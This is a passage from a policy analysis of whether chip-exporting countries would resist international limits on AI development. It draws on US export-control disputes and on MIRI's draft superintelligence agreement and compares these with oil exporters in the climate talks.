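South Korea has the strongest economic motive to resist AI limits because chips make up about half of its exports. Unlike in Saudi Arabia, the money reaches voters through share ownership. Roughly five million South Koreans own Samsung shares, and the national pension fund holds about 7 percent of the company. A government that accepted an AI limit would have to explain the fall in Samsung's share price to a large part of the electorate.

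Chip factories are more adaptable than oil fields because they can also make processors or memory for phones and cars, but they lose value faster when idle. At a 7 percent discount rate, an oil producer that sells $100 of oil three years late loses about $18 in present value. A chip factory whose equipment stays competitive for five years permanently loses three fifths of its income if it is idle for the first three. Even a short halt could therefore provoke strong resistance from chipmakers.

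### Security, vetoes and the choice of forum

Taiwan is the clearest example of a chip exporter with a motive to resist AI limits but no vote at the UN. China's government has kept it out of the UN since 1971, so it could not object to a text at a UN conference on AI. It also buys most of its weapons from the United States, so openly defying a limit that the United States backed would be very risky. South Korea has a seat at the UN, but about 28,500 American troops help defend it.

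This dependence would make both governments more cooperative only if the United States wanted the limit. If the United States opposed the limit, they would have the same reason to oppose it too. Saudi Arabia also relies on American weapons, but American governments have not made supplying them conditional on its conduct in the climate talks, and the Trump administration sided with Saudi Arabia over the carbon price on shipping.

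The United States and China do not need procedural tactics to resist AI limits. Most frontier AI development happens there, so either country could make an international limit largely pointless by staying out. Chip income is a small part of both economies, so if they refused to join, it would more likely be for military advantage, to stay ahead in AI, or because of AI companies' influence than to protect that income.

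The Gulf hosts need American permission to import the best chips, so they have a lot to lose from a quarrel with Washington. But if governments negotiated an AI limit by consensus in the UN, Saudi Arabia would already have a bloc and thirty years of practice. It might also find new allies among developing countries that saw the limit as a way to keep AI from them. A government can side with an exporter without sharing its economic interest. India imports most of its oil, but it was among the countries that resisted restoring the fossil fuel language in Antalya, according to Outlook India's *COP31 Stalls* (2026).

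### What governments and firms did about chip export controls

American export controls provide the best evidence so far of how chip exporters respond to lost sales. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rules also covered many foreign products made with American technology. TSMC and the South Korean chipmakers complied. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, after months of American pressure.

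Nvidia followed the letter of the export rules while keeping as much of the Chinese market as it could. It designed slower chips for China that fell just below the American thresholds, and designed another each time the government tightened the rules. In April 2025, it had to stop selling the last of these, the H20, in China. In July, Nvidia and AMD said the government would let them resume sales. In return, they would pay the government 15 percent of the revenue, Fortune (2025) reported, and Nvidia said it would follow the government's export rules.

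President Trump had first asked for 20 percent and credited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with talking him down, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Nvidia had expected to sell about $7.1 billion of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025, but lost about a third of that to the ban. It would have been better off paying the government for permission to sell than obeying the ban without compensation, because selling all the chips and paying 15 percent would have left it with about $6 billion instead of $4.7 billion.

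In January 2026 the government replaced this arrangement with a 25 percent tariff on chips, such as Nvidia's more powerful H200, that pass through the United States on their way to foreign customers. Trump called it "a very good deal", according to *US government to take 25% cut of AMD, NVIDIA AI sales*. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, published a commentary criticizing chipmakers for courting the president to win permission to sell to China. Their efforts look more like ordinary corporate lobbying than Saudi diplomacy, but they changed the policy within months.

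#### South Korea's exemptions

South Korea's main aim was to keep its companies' Chinese factories running. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026), summarising an East Asia Forum article, reports that SK Hynix has 30 to 40 percent of its memory capacity in China and that Samsung makes about a third of its flash memory there. The factories need American equipment, and in 2023 the United States exempted both companies from applying for a licence for each shipment. It revoked the exemption in September 2025 and now issues licences for a year at a time.

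Samsung and SK Hynix have mostly adapted. Samsung said it was upgrading its Chinese plant in close cooperation with Washington, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. As a precaution against tighter rules, both have also tested Chinese equipment, which costs 20 to 30 percent less than Western machines, according to the Thai business news site Bangkokbiznews (2026).

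The dispute sharpened in late 2026. Solidigm, an American subsidiary of SK Hynix, wanted permission to install more American equipment in its factory in Dalian, China. John Lee (2026), in *SK Hynix's China plans pose test for US semiconductor investment goals*, saw a growing conflict between America's limits on factories in China and its wish to attract South Korean investment. Solidigm then dropped its plan to spend about $45 billion on two factories in New York after struggling to get the export approval, Lee Min-hyung (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*.

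If the company withheld the investment because of the licence, it used a form of issue linkage, but it may also have had commercial reasons. The American government applied pressure too, threatening higher tariffs unless South Korean chipmakers expanded production in the United States. A government proposal mentioned duties of up to 25 percent. James Jungbok Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that the United States needs South Korean companies, which is true for memory chips. Each country can hurt the other, but South Korea also depends on the United States for its defence.

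The American rules still reach further into the supply chain. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department sharply cut back a fast-track procedure for chips that approved companies package and test, to stop Chinese buyers from using shell companies in other countries. The South Korean newspaper ETNews (2026) reported fears that this would hurt Samsung's contract chipmaking and South Korean packaging firms.

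#### The Dutch protest

The Netherlands has openly opposed the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require allies to tighten their controls on chipmaking equipment for China or face American restrictions. The bill covers the sale and servicing of immersion lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML, an older type than those used for the most advanced chips.

By June 2026, Dutch ministers had travelled to Washington twice in a short period to discuss a US bill to curb ASML's exports (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*). By 18 November, the government had called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could end ASML's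 business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*).

*Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reports that parliament backed ASML. Sjoerdsma said he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) reports that if the bill passed, the Netherlands would ask the United States not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU. Ma writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that tends to report on quarrels between Western allies, but the account of the minister's plans comes from Reuters.

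The Dutch government accepted earlier controls, so it does not object to every restriction. Its resistance grew when the United States tried to impose a broader one without its consent. Unlike Taiwan, the Netherlands could also count on support from a bloc, the EU, which makes retaliation more damaging to the United States.

#### China's retaliation and the question of compensation

China, the target of the controls, complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022 and later restricted exports of metals that chipmakers need. MeriTalk reports that in late 2025 the United States suspended a rule that had extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and that the suspension runs until November 2026. The suspension was part of a truce in which China also eased its controls on rare earth metals. An exporter can win concessions without a treaty or a vote if it controls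 something the other side needs.

Dutch ministers' public demands were about keeping ASML's sales, not about being paid for losing them. South Korea's exemptions served the same purpose. Governments may still have asked for compensation in private.

American chip subsidies came closest to paying exporters for restraint. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, chipmakers could receive billions of dollars for building factories in the United States if they agreed not to substantially expand advanced production in China for ten years. TSMC was awarded up to $6.6 billion. Congress meant the money to get factories built and did not base it on the sales chipmakers would lose in China.

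### How an AI limit would differ from export controls

Export controls help a seller's rivals. If ASML cannot sell to China, Chinese equipment makers gain customers and may compete more strongly with ASML elsewhere a few years later. Dutch ministers can fairly ask why their company should lose sales to a policy that may not even stop China from getting the machines.

A limit that applied to every producer would remove this objection, because no rival could take the lost sales and a minister could tell voters that competitors were making the same sacrifice. Some of the resistance to export controls should therefore disappear under a general limit.

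But sellers could no longer make up for lost sales by selling to other customers, as Nvidia did after losing sales in China. The losses could be several times larger, and chipmakers would have a reason to fight the whole policy instead of asking for exemptions.

The United States imposed the export controls to keep an advantage over China, whereas an AI limit would require it to restrain its own companies. Its allies complied with the controls partly because they need American protection. Their compliance since 2022 is good evidence that they would follow American pressure, but weak evidence that they would help create an agreement the United States did not want.

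### What the MIRI draft agreement asks of chip exporters

Several researchers have drafted agreements of this kind. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, modelled partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction. No government has adopted the draft, and its drafters accept that the political will does not yet exist.

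The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Companies could keep using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

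#### Who decides

An Executive Council would run the agreement, starting with the United States and China as members and able to admit others later. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that carries out the rules. Other countries could join the agreement, suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but only the council could adopt amendments. Unless they won seats on the council, South Korea and the Netherlands would have less formal power than Saudi Arabia has at a COP.

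Under the MIRI draft, a state that wanted more AI development would also gain much less by blocking decisions than oil exporters do in the climate talks. When the parties to the climate convention fail to agree, governments take on no new commitments and exporters go on selling oil. Under the draft, the limits would already be in force. If American and Chinese inspectors disagreed about a large training run, it could not begin, and if the council could not agree to relax a limit, the limit would stay.

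This protection would weaken if AI methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take only 10²² in a little over four years. The council would then have to lower the thresholds, but either member could block the change. The head of the technical body could lower them in an emergency, but only for thirty days without the council's approval. The draft restricts AI research partly because better methods would weaken this protection.

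#### What would happen to chip sales

Parties could normally sell AI chips to one another but not to countries outside the agreement. The council could also cap yearly production, leaving room for replacements and "modest expansion". In the earlier example, holding the total number of chips steady cut yearly sales by 60 percent. If the council did this and other customers replaced half of the lost sales, the earlier formula gives a loss of about 1.9 percent of GDP for Taiwan and 4 percent for South Korea.

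The draft's limits on research into more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them could hurt exporters further. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML earn much of their rent by staying ahead of competitors, who would have time to catch up if progress stopped. Customers would also have less reason to replace chips that still worked. The drafters expect monitoring of AI chip factories to have little effect on other products, but limits on manufacturing research could also affect phone chips, because factories use many of the same methods to make both.

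Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan "would impose costs on industry and financial markets", but none of the draft's fifteen articles provides compensation to states for lost chip sales. The drafters expect countries to join out of fear of superintelligence, to get supervised access to chips, or to avoid sanctions. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by others. The draft permits military action, as a last resort, against facilities that are developing superintelligence.

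Leaving would be very expensive for a chip exporter. A member would have to give a year's notice and then remove its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory, or make them permanently unusable. The Paris Agreement also requires a year's notice, but a state that leaves does not have to dismantle anything. For Taiwan or South Korea, leaving under these terms would mean losing the most valuable part of its industry. The clause makes withdrawal less likely, but gives both governments a strong reason to bargain hard before joining.

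#### Taiwan's problem

The drafters suggest that Taiwan follow the precedent it set with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Nuclear inspections did not threaten Taiwan's largest industry, however. The MIRI draft requires the council's consensus for any transfer of AI chipmaking equipment between members, and normally bars transfers to non-members. Unless Taiwan obtained special terms, China could veto the delivery of an ASML machine to TSMC. Many people in Taiwan also believe that the world's need for Taiwanese chips helps deter a Chinese attack. Taiwan's government might accept the loss of income but still reject the agreement because it would give China this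 power over Taiwanese factories.

Taiwan would have some leverage even without a vote. Under the draft, any AI chip factory without proper monitoring would have to stop making AI chips, and monitors cannot work in TSMC's factories without Taiwanese cooperation. Oil is different because an importing country can tax petrol without entering a Saudi oil field. Supporters of an AI limit would need chip exporters' cooperation, as the industrialised countries needed China's and India's in the ozone treaty.

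#### How much a government would have to fear AI

The harm a chip exporter faces from AI could outweigh what it would lose by limiting AI. Suppose joining an agreement cost South Korea 4 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or 40 percent of one year's GDP in total. A government that valued the country's future at thirty years of GDP would find joining worthwhile if doing so reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 1.3 percentage points. Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance should be enough to persuade governments to act.

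Whether a chip-exporting government would support AI limits depends on whether it believes in the danger and thinks that joining would reduce it. If South Korean officials expected the United States and China to build superintelligence anyway, they would see only the cost of joining. Saudi Arabia faces dangerous heat at home, but it can hope that others will adapt or cut emissions. A government that took the risk of extinction seriously could not expect to escape it that way. This is the best reason to think that chip exporters might behave differently from oil exporters.

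### A share in the project instead of a payment

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from the research group Forethought, instead proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The members would include the United States, four close English-speaking allies, and countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964, whose members received votes and returns in proportion to the money they invested.

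Chip exporters would have a stake in the project's success and would probably sell it a great many chips, so they would not need compensation for lost sales. But the proposal is for building powerful AI cautiously, and it includes little about what an exporter should receive if governments decide to stop. China is not among the founding members named and might respond with a rival project. MIRI gives China a central role for that reason, and gives the suppliers a smaller one.

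### Payments, buyouts, small groups and time limits

A general promise to compensate chip exporters would repeat the worst problems of the oil claim. The amount of compensation would depend on how much they would have sold without limits on AI, which is as hard to predict as oil income was. A loss of 4 percent of South Korea's GDP would be more than $70 billion a year. By comparison, the fund that helped developing countries protect the ozone layer has spent a little over $4 billion since 1991. Much of Taiwan's compensation would go to shareholders abroad.

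Paying for specific costs is more promising. Governments could cover the cost of monitoring factories, converting memory-chip production lines or retraining engineers, and auditors could check each bill. Scher and colleagues mention a centre founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, and suggest that incentives could likewise keep AI researchers away from banned projects. These payments would not require agreement on how large the AI boom would otherwise have become.

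The MIRI draft provides for payments to people who already own chips. Governments could buy the chips or help owners move them into monitored data centres, for example by offering cheap electricity. They could also buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, ten million H100s would cost about $310 billion, less than Nvidia's annual gross profit at its current rate.

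Such a buyout has an advantage over the Yasuní scheme, because inspectors can count chips and watch their destruction, whereas a later government can still drill for oil that an earlier one promised to leave in the ground. But the money would go to data centre owners, and TSMC and SK Hynix would still lose future orders. Companies that expected a generous price might also buy more chips before the agreement began. Governments would have to fix the price early and combine the buyout with a limit on new production.

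Agreements among a few countries look more effective for chips than for oil, because outsiders can buy the oil that members stop burning. A group that included the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would control most of the advanced chip supply chain, so outsiders could not easily replace what it withheld. China is the main exception because it makes its own AI chips, and an agreement without it would also look like another export control. The group would therefore need to include China while staying small enough to avoid a UN-style consensus. Including China would raise Taiwan's problem again.

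The members would still need to decide what happens when they disagree. If each could veto the start of a limit, one hesitant member could hold up the rest, as in the climate talks. If they agreed on the limit first and required consensus to relax it, the limit would stay in place while they disagreed. Anticipating this, exporters might demand a seat on the council or a production guarantee in return for signing.

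A time limit on the halt might make an agreement easier to accept, because a chipmaker could expect its customers to come back. The benefit would be limited, since idle factories lose value quickly and investors would not know whether governments would extend the halt. MIRI's draft has no end date, and MIRI argues that five years might be too short to make superintelligence safe.

The renewal rule matters as much as the length of the limit. If a three-year limit expired unless every member agreed to extend it, chip exporters could demand new concessions every three years, and any one member could end the limit by refusing. Oil exporters have gained a great deal from being able to block decisions by withholding agreement. A limit that continued unless the members agreed to end it would give chip exporters less leverage, but they would be much more reluctant to sign it.
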